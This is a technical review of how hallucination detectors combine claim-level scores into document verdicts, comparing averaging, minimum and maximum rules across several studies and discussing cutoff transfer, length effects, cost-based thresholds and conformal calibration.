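Bouchard and colleagues compared the plain average, the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted average of the claim scores. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Answers contained 22 to 32 claims on average. Most of the scoring methods rated a claim by how well it agreed with ten other answers from the same model to the same prompt.

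Gemini-2.5-Flash graded each claim against the matching Wikipedia article, and the average of an answer's claim grades was its target grade. The measure was the Pearson correlation between the answers' combined scores and their target grades, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none.

The plain average did best overall, but the geometric mean and the rank-weighted average were close behind and beat it in about a fifth of the combinations of language model and scoring method. Using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

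Bouchard and colleagues conclude that isolated low-confidence claims are poor indicators of an answer's overall factuality. That conclusion holds if overall factuality means the share of correct claims, but it doesn't settle whether an isolated low-confidence claim indicates that the answer contains an error.

A perfect verifier, with no noise in its claim scores, would have made the minimum look even worse on this target. The plain average would match the grade exactly, with a correlation of 1, while the minimum would be 0 for every answer with at least one error. GPT-4o's biographies were the most accurate set, with 79% of claims correct and about 24 claims each. If errors were independent, fewer than one in 200 of these biographies would be error-free, and the minimum's correlation with the grade would be about 0.15.

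The same calculation shows why these data could hardly have tested a strict rule. With a strict label, nearly every answer would count as hallucinated, and a detector that flagged everything would be almost always right. (Errors do cluster, so the real number of clean biographies is probably higher than the calculation suggests.)

How claims were scored mattered about as much as the rule. The next table shows the correlations when the plain average is used with each of two scoring formulas described earlier, the entailment probability and one minus the contradiction probability (non-contradiction).

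| Language model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: non-contradiction | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

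Entailment did better on biographies by an average of 0.21, but non-contradiction did better on the science and geography questions by an average of 0.16. Both differences are at least as large as the typical loss from switching to the minimum. A developer who chooses averaging but uses the wrong score for the subject could easily lose more than they gained from the choice of rule.

Scoring claims by agreement between answers also hurts the minimum because true claims can get low scores. A model may mention a correct but obscure detail in one answer and leave it out of the other ten, and the minimum then gives the whole answer that detail's low score. A verifier that reads a source containing the detail would not score it low for this reason, so the minimum's loss might be smaller in a faithfulness detector.

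Bouchard and colleagues recommend averaging only as a general default. They note that taking the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more than estimating average accuracy.

They also tested a procedure that drops the claims below a confidence threshold, averages the scores of the rest, and has a language model rewrite the answer from what remains. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. The new average applies only to the rewritten answer, not the original. In the ten-claim example from earlier, removing the claim at 0.10 raises the mean from 0.865 to 0.95, so a detector that used this average to judge the original text would pass it because the low-scoring claim had been left out.

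### Facts within a sentence

Sawczyn and colleagues compared the mean and the maximum of the fact scores in each sentence, which contained about three facts on average. They used a strict target, which was whether human annotators had marked the sentence as containing a hallucination. Their FactSelfCheck scores measure hallucination, so the maximum corresponds to the minimum support score.

The experiments used two datasets. WikiBio has 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, and 73% of them are hallucinated. FavaMultiSamples has 5,660 sentences from answers to wide-ranging questions, and 22% are hallucinated. Three scoring methods compared each fact with 20 other answers. The first had Llama-3.1-70B check the fact against the text of those answers, the second had it check the fact against lists of facts extracted from them, and the third counted how many of the lists contained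 the identical fact.

The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about the base rate, so chance is 73 on WikiBio and 22 on FavaMultiSamples.

| Dataset and scoring method | Maximum | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio, text check | 92.45 | 91.01 | 1.44 |
| WikiBio, fact-list check | 91.82 | 90.24 | 1.58 |
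| WikiBio, counting | 88.48 | 88.25 | 0.23 |
| FavaMultiSamples, text check | 42.80 | 37.13 | 5.67 |
| FavaMultiSamples, fact-list check | 40.63 | 35.81 | 4.82 |
| FavaMultiSamples, counting | 48.52 | 36.16 | 12.36 |

The maximum outperformed the mean in all six comparisons, slightly on WikiBio and by a lot on FavaMultiSamples. The number of false facts per sentence may explain the difference. When GPT-4o checked the facts extracted from WikiBio against Wikipedia, it found 3,705 of 5,488 unsupported, or 68%. If most facts in a bad sentence are false, the mean is nearly as high as the maximum, and the two rules rank sentences similarly. Errors in FavaMultiSamples are rarer, so a bad sentence there is more likely to contain one false fact among true ones, and the mean dilutes that error. Sawczyn and colleagues didn't label individual facts in FavaMultiSamples, so this explanation is a guess.

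The maximum's advantage is also concentrated among the most suspicious sentences. Sawczyn and colleagues repeated the measurement with factual sentences as the positive class, which rewards a detector for putting factual sentences at the safe end of the ranking. On FavaMultiSamples, the maximum's lead shrank to between 0.06 and 0.36 points. On WikiBio, it stayed at 1.7 to 1.8 points for the two methods that use Llama, but with counting the mean was ahead, 55.27 to 53.86. On FavaMultiSamples, the maximum is therefore clearly better for a reviewer who reads the most suspicious sentences first, but the choice hardly matters for someone who wants to approve the safest sentences unread.

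The rules can't be distinguished on sentences with no extracted facts (1.2% of WikiBio and 6.1% of FavaMultiSamples), because the system gives every such sentence a score of 0.5. The rules also agree on any sentence with a single fact. A larger limitation is that a rule that works on three facts could behave quite differently on the twenty or more claims in a long answer.

### Short summaries

SummaC is the hardest case to explain by the target alone, because most of its labels are strict, yet averaging performed best. Laban and colleagues tried three operators for each of the two combining steps in the untrained version of their method. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, averaged over six datasets.

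| Combining source sentences by | Combining summary sentences by minimum | By mean | By maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 53.1 | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Mean | 60.5 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| Maximum | 68.8 | 72.1 | 69.1 |

The rule for combining evidence mattered more than the rule for combining claims. Changing how scores were combined over source sentences raised balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 72.1% when the mean was used over summary sentences. Changing how they were combined over summary sentences moved it by at most 3.3 points when the maximum was used over source sentences. That largest difference, between 72.1% and 68.8%, would correspond to precisions of 0.39 and 0.36 if 20% of documents were hallucinated and each detector had equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

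One-sentence summaries probably reduce the measured difference between the rules, because the minimum, mean and maximum of a single sentence's score are the same number. XSum summaries typically have one sentence. They make up all 1,250 test items in XSumFaith and an unstated part of the 1,575 in FRANK, which is between 24% and 54% of the benchmark's 5,212 test summaries. The overall figure weights the six datasets equally, so if the rules tied on all of XSumFaith, the 3.3-point overall gap would mean an average gap of 4.0 points on the other five datasets.

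Tuning also gave the average an advantage. Laban and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for every dataset, and they note that summaries usually have three sentences or fewer. If the entailment scores are close to 0 or 1, one unsupported sentence in three lowers the mean to about 0.67. A cutoff of 0.7 then makes the average an any-fail rule, while a cutoff of 0.5 requires two failures in a three-sentence summary. The minimum is an any-fail rule whatever its cutoff. Tuning can therefore pick the better strictness for each dataset only when the scores are averaged, so the average can beat the minimum even if lenient rules have no general advantage.

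Suppose a verifier fails 80% of false sentences and 20% of true ones, and hallucinated summaries have two false sentences out of three. Any-fail has a balanced accuracy of 74%, and requiring two failures raises it to 80%. If only one sentence in three is false, any-fail does better, with 69% against 60% for two failures. An average with a tuned cutoff can match the better rule in both cases.

The maximum's score of 69.1%, slightly above the minimum's, is stranger because the maximum judges a summary only by its best-supported sentence and so should be bad at finding one false sentence among true ones. One-sentence summaries account for part of this result. Another likely reason is that sentence scores within a summary are correlated. SummEval, for instance, mixes the output of seven systems that copy sentences from the source with that of sixteen that write their own. Copied sentences all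 get high entailment scores and are rarely wrong, while rewritten ones tend to score lower and contain more errors. Any of the three operators would detect that difference. The benchmark may therefore partly reward a detector for recognising copied text, which it can do without checking any claim correctly.

### Does averaging cancel the verifier's noise?

The usual explanation for the average's success is that a verifier's random mistakes cancel out. Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* for their model ALIGN, a small language model trained on 5.9 million examples to judge whether one text supports all the information in another. ALIGN splits the source into chunks of up to a few hundred words and scores each sentence of the document against every chunk. Like the untrained SummaC, it keeps each sentence's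 highest score and averages these scores across the document.

Zha and colleagues also tried taking the minimum over sentences instead of the average. On their tests of factual consistency, which cover summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases, the average agreed better with human annotation overall. They speculate, without testing it separately, that averaging removes some of the noise in the scores, while one score that is too low can make the minimum too low. Many texts in the fact verification and paraphrase datasets are single sentences, for which the average and the minimum are the same.

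Averaging claim scores reduces the noise, but it reduces the signal from a single false claim even more. Suppose the errors in the scores are independent, with a standard deviation of σ. The error in an average of *n* scores then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, or 0.22σ for 20 claims. If a false claim scores *d* standard deviations lower than a true one, a single false claim lowers the average by only dσ/n. A lone error therefore becomes harder to detect as the document grows.

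With normally distributed scores, the AUROC of the average for separating documents with *k* false claims from faithful ones is

Φ(kd / √(2n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The minimum has no such simple formula, but its AUROC can be computed numerically. The next table does this for documents of 20 claims and two verifiers. The weaker one has *d* = 1 and scores a random false claim below a random true one 76% of the time. The stronger one is the verifier from the earlier worked example, which fails 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. It has *d* = 2.5 and ranks such a pair correctly 96% of the time.

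| False claims among 20 | Weaker verifier: mean | Weaker verifier: minimum | Stronger verifier: mean | Stronger verifier: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even with the strict target used in this table, averaging performs best when the verifier is weak and errors are numerous. Bouchard and colleagues worked under those conditions. Their best claim scores had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the language model and dataset, and answers contained roughly five to ten false claims on average. Averaging might well have performed best there even if they had found enough error-free answers to use a strict label.

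The stronger verifier reverses the result for documents with few errors. When one claim in twenty is false, taking the minimum gives an AUROC of 0.81, while averaging gives 0.65. The noise explanation therefore justifies averaging only when the verifier judges single claims poorly and hallucinated documents usually contain several errors.

Independence matters here too. If the errors on any two claims in a document have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average's error is

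σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

For 20 claims and ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the mean error is 0.49σ, more than twice the value for independent errors. Averaging does not remove an error that lowers every score in a document.

The experiments give indirect evidence of how much random noise is left to cancel. Bouchard and colleagues varied the number of other answers used to score a claim. Going from one to three raised the claim-level AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. So using ten answers removed most of the randomness from sampling before any claims were combined. The remaining mistakes, such as those on true but obscure details that the model rarely repeats, would recur however many answers it gave. Averaging over claims can still offset these mistakes if they are unrelated from claim to claim.

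FactSelfCheck's counting method fits the explanation less well. It was the least accurate of the three methods at judging individual facts on WikiBio, with an AUC-PR of 88.0 against 92.3 and 93.4, probably because it needs an exact match. If noise were the main reason to average, this method should gain least from using the maximum. It did gain least on WikiBio, by 0.23 points, but on FavaMultiSamples it gained by far the most, 12.36 points.

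The direction of the noise also matters. Zha and colleagues worry about scores that are too low, which make true claims fail and raise the minimum rule's false alarms. Laban and colleagues describe a different weakness in the untrained SummaC, which relies on extreme scores, so a single spurious match can make a false claim look supported. Suppose each unrelated source sentence has a 1% chance of producing such a match. With 33 source sentences, about the average in the FactCC test set, a false claim would pass as supported 28% of the time. Averaging over the other claims in the summary does not correct this, because their scores contain no information about the spurious match.

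To reduce noise, a developer can score each claim several times or with several verifiers, then average each claim's scores before aggregating across claims. This keeps a false claim's low score separate from the scores of unrelated true claims. Averaging helps less when the repeated checks share mistakes, and they can share many, as in Kohli's panel of nine models.

None of these comparisons reports precision and recall at a fixed cutoff for each rule, though someone deploying a detector would need those figures. Correlation, AUROC and AUC-PR don't depend on a chosen cutoff, and SummaC's balanced accuracy depends on cutoffs tuned with labelled data. Meshkov's test of adjustable strictness, which used a language model as verifier, also measured correlation. The margins below are in different units, so they can't be compared across rows.

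| Comparison | Target | Winning rule | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues, long answers | Share of correct claims | Plain average | 0.10 to 0.17 in Pearson correlation over the minimum |
| Sawczyn and colleagues, WikiBio | Any hallucination in the sentence | Maximum hallucination score | 0.2 to 1.6 points of AUC-PR over the mean |
| Sawczyn and colleagues, FavaMultiSamples | Any hallucination in the sentence | Maximum hallucination score | 4.8 to 12.4 points of AUC-PR over the mean |
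| Laban and colleagues, news summaries | Yes-or-no label for the summary, mostly strict | Mean | 3.3 points of balanced accuracy over the minimum |
| Zha and colleagues, mixed texts | Yes-or-no labels and human ratings | Mean | Better agreement with annotators overall |

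## Which rules carry over to new datasets, and how should the cutoff be set?

A developer with a new kind of document often has to reuse a cutoff chosen on other data, and a detector can lose part of its performance on the new documents.

- The *ranking* carries over if hallucinated documents still tend to score worse than faithful ones, which AUROC measures.
- The *cutoff* carries over if the same number still gives roughly the same recall and document false-alarm rate.
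- *Precision* carries over if recall and the false-alarm rate both hold and the base rate stays the same.

The SummaC benchmark provides little evidence about fixed cutoffs because Laban and colleagues tuned a separate cutoff for each dataset on validation sets of 634 to 1,281 labelled summaries. Even with this tuning, the untrained SummaC method's balanced accuracy ranged from 58.4% to 83.8% across datasets. A classifier trained on the artificial errors of the FactCC dataset scored 75.9% on FactCC's own test set and 57.6% to 63.1% on the other five datasets.

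### Rankings and cutoffs on new data

Qiao and colleagues tested several combining rules across datasets, though not on claim verdicts. Their detectors use the probability that a language model gives to each word of an answer, without consulting a source, but they still have to combine many local scores into one for the whole answer. The table gives the AUROC of four ways to do this on short answers to questions, RAGTruth's longer responses and FELM's open-ended answers.

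| Score for the whole answer | Short answers | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest single word | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Lowest pair of neighbouring words | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lowest sentence average | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Average over the whole answer | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Ranking answers by their lowest-scoring word worked best on short answers but did worse than chance on RAGTruth. A long answer has many words, and one rare but correct name is enough to make it look suspicious. Averaging the scores within each sentence and then taking the lowest sentence average was mediocre on short answers but lost almost nothing on RAGTruth. A minimum over larger, averaged units may therefore carry over to new datasets better than a minimum over single words, although three groups of data are limited evidence.

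Qiao and colleagues also tested fixed cutoffs. For each of four question-answering datasets, they took the cutoff that maximised recall minus the false-alarm rate and applied it unchanged to the other three. With four language models and two ways of labelling answers, each method had 96 transfers. Balanced accuracy averaged 69.3% for the lowest pair of words, 69.6% for the lowest single word and 64.3% for the lowest single token. For the lowest pair, the average for a given source and target ranged from 62.4% to 75.1%. All four datasets consist of short answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cutoff carries over to much longer documents. The lowest single word, which had the highest average here, is also the score whose ranking collapsed on RAGTruth.

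### HallDetect on four datasets

Oukelmoun and colleagues did keep one cutoff for claim-based detection, 0.5, across four datasets: news summaries (QAGS-CNN/DM), dialogue summaries (TofuEval), summaries with planted errors (FalseSum) and biomedical answers (PubMedQA). Their detector, HallDetect, uses the geometric mean of the claim scores and automatically flags a text if any claim scores zero or below. They ran it with three language models as claim extractors. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

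| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.63, 0.97 | 0.58, 1.00 | 0.64, 0.96 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.22, 0.94 | 0.21, 0.95 | 0.21, 0.82 |
| Planted errors | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.53, 0.93 | 0.59, 0.95 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.31, 0.89 | 0.51, 0.98 | 0.47, 0.98 |

Recall stayed between 0.82 and 1.00 across the datasets, while precision was about two thirds lower on dialogue than on news. The steady recall is limited evidence that the cutoff carries over, because a detector that flags nearly everything has high recall on any dataset. False-alarm rates would show whether that happened here, but Oukelmoun and colleagues don't report them or the base rates needed to calculate them.

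A difference in base rate alone could explain the whole fall in precision. If half of the news summaries are hallucinated, the precision of 0.627 and recall of 0.970 with the Mistral extractor imply a false-alarm rate of 0.58. The next table applies that rate to the dialogue summaries at several base rates. The last column shows the false-alarm rate that would produce the observed precision of 0.224 at each base rate.

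| Assumed base rate in dialogue | Precision if the false-alarm rate stays at 0.58 | False-alarm rate that fits the observed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 15% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 23% | 0.33 | 0.98 |

If the base rate is 15%, it can explain the whole drop in precision without any change in the detector. If it is 20%, the base rate alone lowers precision from 0.63 to 0.29, and extra false alarms account for the rest of the drop. The base rate can't be much above 23%, because the false-alarm rate would then have to exceed 1 to explain the drop.

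In the same experiment, a baseline that used the same NLI model to judge whole texts instead of claims lost even more precision, falling from 0.833 on news to 0.208 on dialogue. If both detectors judged the same documents, a change in the base rate alone cannot explain both drops, because the odds of a document being hallucinated would have to fall by a factor of 5.7 to explain HallDetect's drop and 16.7 to explain the baseline's. In that case, at least one detector's false-alarm rate must have changed, so its cutoff of 0.5 did not carry over.

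The choice of claim extractor also affects precision. On the biomedical answers, with the same cutoff and verifier, precision was 0.31 with Mistral and 0.51 with Llama. If both extractors were run on the same answers, the false-alarm rate was about 2.2 times as high with Mistral. A cutoff is specific to the whole pipeline, so a developer who replaces the extractor should set it again.

Oukelmoun and colleagues call their lead on dialogue "modest rather than practically sufficient" and claim no superiority on biomedical answers. They acknowledge that they report one run per setting, with no precision-recall curves or significance tests, and that they did not compare HallDetect with SummaC or MiniCheck, the methods most similar to it. They also trace many errors to pronouns. When the extractor separates a pronoun from the name it refers to, a true claim can look contradicted, and their rule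 then flags the whole response because of that one claim.

HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims per response (or four per sentence, if that is fewer). The cap stops false alarms from growing without limit in long documents, but it can leave some claims unchecked. If a document makes twenty claims, one of them false, and the extractor picks ten at random, the false claim goes unchecked half the time. This problem would rarely appear in short summaries, but it would in a long report.

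### What length does to a fixed cutoff

As documents get longer, the results of different rules shift in different directions. Suppose the verifier from the earlier examples, which fails 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, makes independent errors, and each hallucinated document has one false claim.

| Rule | 5 claims: false alarms | 5 claims: recall | 20 claims: false alarms | 20 claims: recall |
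|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-fail | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Supported share below 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With five claims, the any-fail rule and the share rule flag the same documents, because a single failure lowers the share of supported claims to the 0.80 cutoff. With twenty claims, the share rule needs four failures to flag a document, while any-fail still needs only one. A developer who tuned both rules on short summaries would see no difference between them, but on longer reports any-fail would flag too many documents and the share rule almost none.

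Longer documents also contain more real errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 100 to 500 words and checked every claim. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things such as viruses and concepts, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one. Length alone accounts for a fivefold increase, and the higher error rate accounts for the rest.

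This seems to happen because the model runs out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues found little sign that one error leads to another. The correlation between errors in neighbouring claims was only about 0.1, and it was close to zero for claims further apart. When they falsified the first sentence of each biography and let the model continue, the supported share of the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. Weak correlation means that errors are spread over many long documents instead of being concentrated in a few, so most long biographies will contain at least one.

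Length alone can therefore predict hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on short answers from two language models, labelled by GPT-4o-mini. Answer length had a mean AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning. Much of some detectors' performance may come from length. For example, Eigenscore's scores had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

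Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, found a stronger relation between length and hallucination in 15,408 outputs from six models that interpret chest X-rays. Length had an AUROC of 0.78 overall and 0.91 for one model. Hallucinations, which here include overlooked findings, appeared in 97.3% of the longest fifth of outputs and 34.6% of the second-shortest fifth. A cutoff of 745 characters caught 68.7% of the hallucinated outputs and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the others.

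Much of that relation comes from the type of question. Yes-or-no questions about one finding got short answers that were often right, while requests for a differential diagnosis got long answers, nearly all of which contained an error. Within each type, the AUROC of length was 0.79 for diagnoses, 0.65 for open descriptions and 0.45 for yes-or-no questions, where it was slightly worse than guessing. A length cutoff tuned on a mixture of question types would be useless in a product that asks only yes-or-no questions.

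The effect on false alarms shows up among correct answers, which contain no real errors. Qiao and colleagues set recall at 80% and compared the shortest and longest quarters of answers to short questions.

| Score for the whole answer | False-alarm rate, shortest quarter | False-alarm rate, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest single word | 25% | 77% |
| Lowest pair of neighbouring words | 30% | 71% |
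| Lowest single token | 40% | 67% |
| Average over the whole answer | 57% | 54% |

As answers get longer, false alarms rise steeply for every score based on a minimum but hardly change for the average, which performs poorly at every length. If the same cutoff applied at all lengths and word-level errors were independent, the rise from 25% to 77% would be consistent with answers becoming about five times as long. The labels may exaggerate or partly hide this trend because they depend on similarity to a reference answer, and a long correct answer can differ a lot from a short reference.

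### A test that separates real errors from false alarms

None of these studies separates the two effects of length for a detector that checks claims against a source. A developer could do it in four steps:

1. Collect documents that careful reviewers have confirmed as faithful, group them by number of claims, and record how often the detector flags each group. No real error can inflate these rates.
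2. Lengthen the short faithful documents with new true statements taken from the source, and run the detector again. Any extra flags come from the added material, since the original text is unchanged.
3. Insert one false claim into the short and the long version of each document, and record whether the verifier fails that particular claim.
4. Label a random sample of real documents in each length group to find its base rate.

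The statements added in step 2 have to be new. *The Illusion of Progress* describes an experiment that repeated sentences from an answer, and the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.85 to 0.96 although the content stayed the same. In a claim-based detector, repetition would mostly reproduce the same verdicts.

Writing h for the base rate in a length group, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of documents flagged in that group is

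hR + (1 − h)F.

Suppose 1.8% of claims are false, so that about 9% of 5-claim documents and 30% of 20-claim documents are hallucinated. With the verifier above, and one false claim per hallucinated document, any-fail flags 28% of the short documents and 73% of the long ones. If 30% of documents were hallucinated but each still had only 5 claims, any-fail would flag 41%. The higher hallucination rate therefore explains 13 points of the 45-point increase, and the larger number of checks per document explains the other 32.

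Comparing documents of similar length is an easier way to check whether a detector finds errors or just long texts. Qiao and colleagues paired hallucinated and clean RAGTruth responses from the same task and scoring model, with word counts within about a quarter of each other. Scoring each response by its lowest-scoring pair of words ranked the hallucinated response as riskier in only 52.3% of 8,142 pairs, which is close to chance. This method's AUROC on all the responses was 0.59, so part of that figure probably came from differences between tasks, models or lengths.

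### Setting a cutoff from costs

A cutoff should depend on what mistakes cost. Let M be the cost of missing a hallucinated document and A the cost of a false alarm. With a base rate of π, the expected cost per document is

π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FA,

and the best cutoff is the one that makes this smallest. If the detector gives each document a calibrated probability *p* of being hallucinated, the solution is to flag it whenever *p* is above A/(A + M). If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6, well below the usual 0.5. Raw support scores are rarely calibrated, so in practice a developer tries several cutoffs on labelled documents and adds up the costs.

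Suppose each miss adds 5 units of loss and each false alarm adds 1 in the earlier example of 1,000 twenty-claim documents. At a base rate of 30%, any-fail produces 449 false alarms and 23 misses, for a total loss of about 562. At 5%, it produces 609 false alarms and 4 misses.

| Policy | Total cost at a 30% base rate | Total cost at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 1,500 | 250 |
| Flag if two claims fail | 864 | 364 |
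| Any-fail | 562 | 628 |
| Flag everything | 700 | 950 |

At a base rate of 30%, any-fail has the lowest loss of the four policies. At 5%, its loss is two and a half times that of having no detector, although the verifier and the weight given to each kind of mistake are the same in both columns. Any-fail is the best policy at 30% if a miss is between about 2.3 and 11 times as bad as a false alarm. At 5%, the range is 19 to 90. For a wrong drug dose, a ratio of 50 seems quite plausible, and any-fail would then be the best policy even at a base rate of 5%.

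The calculation needs the base rate of the new documents. If recall (R) and the false-alarm rate (F) have carried over, a developer can estimate the base rate from the share *q* of documents flagged, as (q − F)/(R − F). This estimate is imprecise when R and F are close. With any-fail's recall of 0.92 and false-alarm rate of 0.64, a sample of 1,000 documents gives a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a base rate of 5% from zero. Labelling 200 randomly chosen documents by hand gives a standard error of about 1.5 points when the true rate is 5%, and also lets the developer check whether the detector still works.

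### Separate cutoffs for short and long documents

A developer can group documents by number of claims and set the claim cutoff in each group so that any-fail flags, say, 10% of the faithful documents. This keeps reviewers from being overwhelmed by false alarms on long reports, but it makes the detector less sensitive as documents grow. If the scores of true and false claims again follow two normal curves of equal width, the verifier would catch a lone false claim 67% of the time in documents of five claims, 47% in documents of twenty and 35% in documents of fifty.

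Using the same false-alarm rate for every group doesn't necessarily minimise the expected loss from errors. Long documents more often contain hallucinations, so a flag on one is more likely to be right, and minimising the loss within each group will usually allow a higher false-alarm rate for long documents. The groups shouldn't be too narrow, since each needs its own labelled documents. With 50 faithful documents in a group, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

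Adding answer length to the score as another sign of hallucination is riskier than using it to choose a cutoff. In the X-ray data, the added term would mostly have reflected the type of question. It would also penalise a long answer in which every claim is right.

### Rechecking failed claims

Under any-fail, the false-alarm rate depends on how often the verifier fails true claims, which a second check of the failed claims can reduce. Zhao and colleagues' fact-checker, BAFE, does this. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own, runs one Google search and judges it again. BAFE counts a claim as an error only if it fails both checks.

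Their example is a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't support that, but the film's page does. On 786 claims judged by three people with full internet access, BAFE agreed with the majority 89.3% of the time. FActScore, which uses only the one Wikipedia page, agreed 70.0% of the time. SAFE, which searches Google five times for every claim, agreed 84.5% of the time and cost seven times as much as BAFE. Much of the gain over FActScore must come from better evidence, because the annotators could look beyond Wikipedia, unlike FActScore. A faithfulness detector has to recheck against the same source, for instance by reading all of it instead of a short window.

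Suppose the recheck clears 80% of the failed claims that are true and, by mistake, 10% of those that are false. The verifier's error rate on true claims falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of false claims it catches falls from 80% to 72%. For twenty-claim documents, any-fail's false-alarm rate drops from 0.64 to 0.18 and its recall from 0.92 to 0.77. In the cost example, the total falls from 562 to 474 at a base rate of 30%, and from 628 to 231 at 5%, where the detector is now slightly better than using no detector. At the 5% base rate, only about 1,040 of the 20,000 claims need the second check.

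A recheck can't catch a false claim that passed the first check, so the first check should be strict. Rechecking also helps much less if the second verifier makes the same mistakes as the first, as the models in Kohli's panel did. It has a better chance of helping if it uses different evidence or a different kind of model.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a cutoff that limits the miss rate without assuming that the scores are probabilities or follow any particular curve. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, applies it to hallucination detection. Suppose higher scores mean more suspicious, and a developer wants to miss at most 5% of hallucinated documents:

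1. Collect documents known to be hallucinated, say 199 of them.
2. Score each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the tenth-lowest score as the cutoff, and flag any new document that scores at least that high.

If a new hallucinated document comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. In general, with *n* calibration documents and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is α(n + 1) rounded down. Sinha's formula rounds up instead, which can raise the expected miss rate above α, but by less than 1/(n + 1). A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration documents.

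This works with any aggregation rule, whether the document's score is the lowest claim score, a mean or a product. Errors within a document can depend on each other in any way, because each document counts as a single example.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 199 documents, the true miss rate of any one cutoff will usually lie between about 2% and 8%. The guarantee also averages over documents, so a detector could miss 10% of short hallucinated documents and none of the long ones. It does not bound false alarms or precision.

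The calibration assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new hallucinated documents resemble the calibration ones as closely as if they had all been shuffled together. A new language model, a new subject or longer documents can break this assumption, but a lower base rate of hallucination does not, because the calibration uses only hallucinated documents.

Sinha aimed for 95% recall on four datasets with a score that averages three signals: the distance in meaning between the response and the source, the lowest entailment score of any sentence, and the share of words with no close match in the source.

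| Dataset | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The method reached the promised recall every time. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinations, it did so by flagging every faithful answer. Lowering the recall target to 80% still left a 90% false-alarm rate. The weakest-sentence score, a minimum rule, did no better by itself, with 94.2% recall and a 100% false-alarm rate. The WikiBio figure is unreliable because only about 19 of the 238 texts are faithful.

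Exchangeability can fail badly. Calibration gave a cutoff of 0.474 on the swapped answers and 0.060 on HaluEval. If the scores are roughly normal, with the means and spreads that Sinha reports, the 0.474 cutoff would miss about 84% of HaluEval's hallucinations, and the 0.060 cutoff would flag about 95% of the faithful answers in the swapped-answer dataset. A developer who calibrates on artificial errors, which are easy to produce, can end up with a guarantee that doesn't apply to the errors a model really makes.

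A developer who cares more about false alarms can calibrate on faithful documents instead. With 199 of them, flagging only new documents that score above the tenth-highest calibration score keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 5%, under the same assumption about new faithful documents. This cutoff does not guarantee any particular level of recall.

When scores for faithful and hallucinated documents overlap this much, a better verifier helps more than a better cutoff. On HaluEval at the same 95% target, an ensemble of two NLI models lowered the false-alarm rate to 57%, with 93% recall. GPT-4o-mini, judging each answer directly without calibration, had a false-alarm rate of 7% and a recall of 67%. Sinha estimates that at 67% recall, the embedding-based detector would still flag about 78% of the faithful answers.
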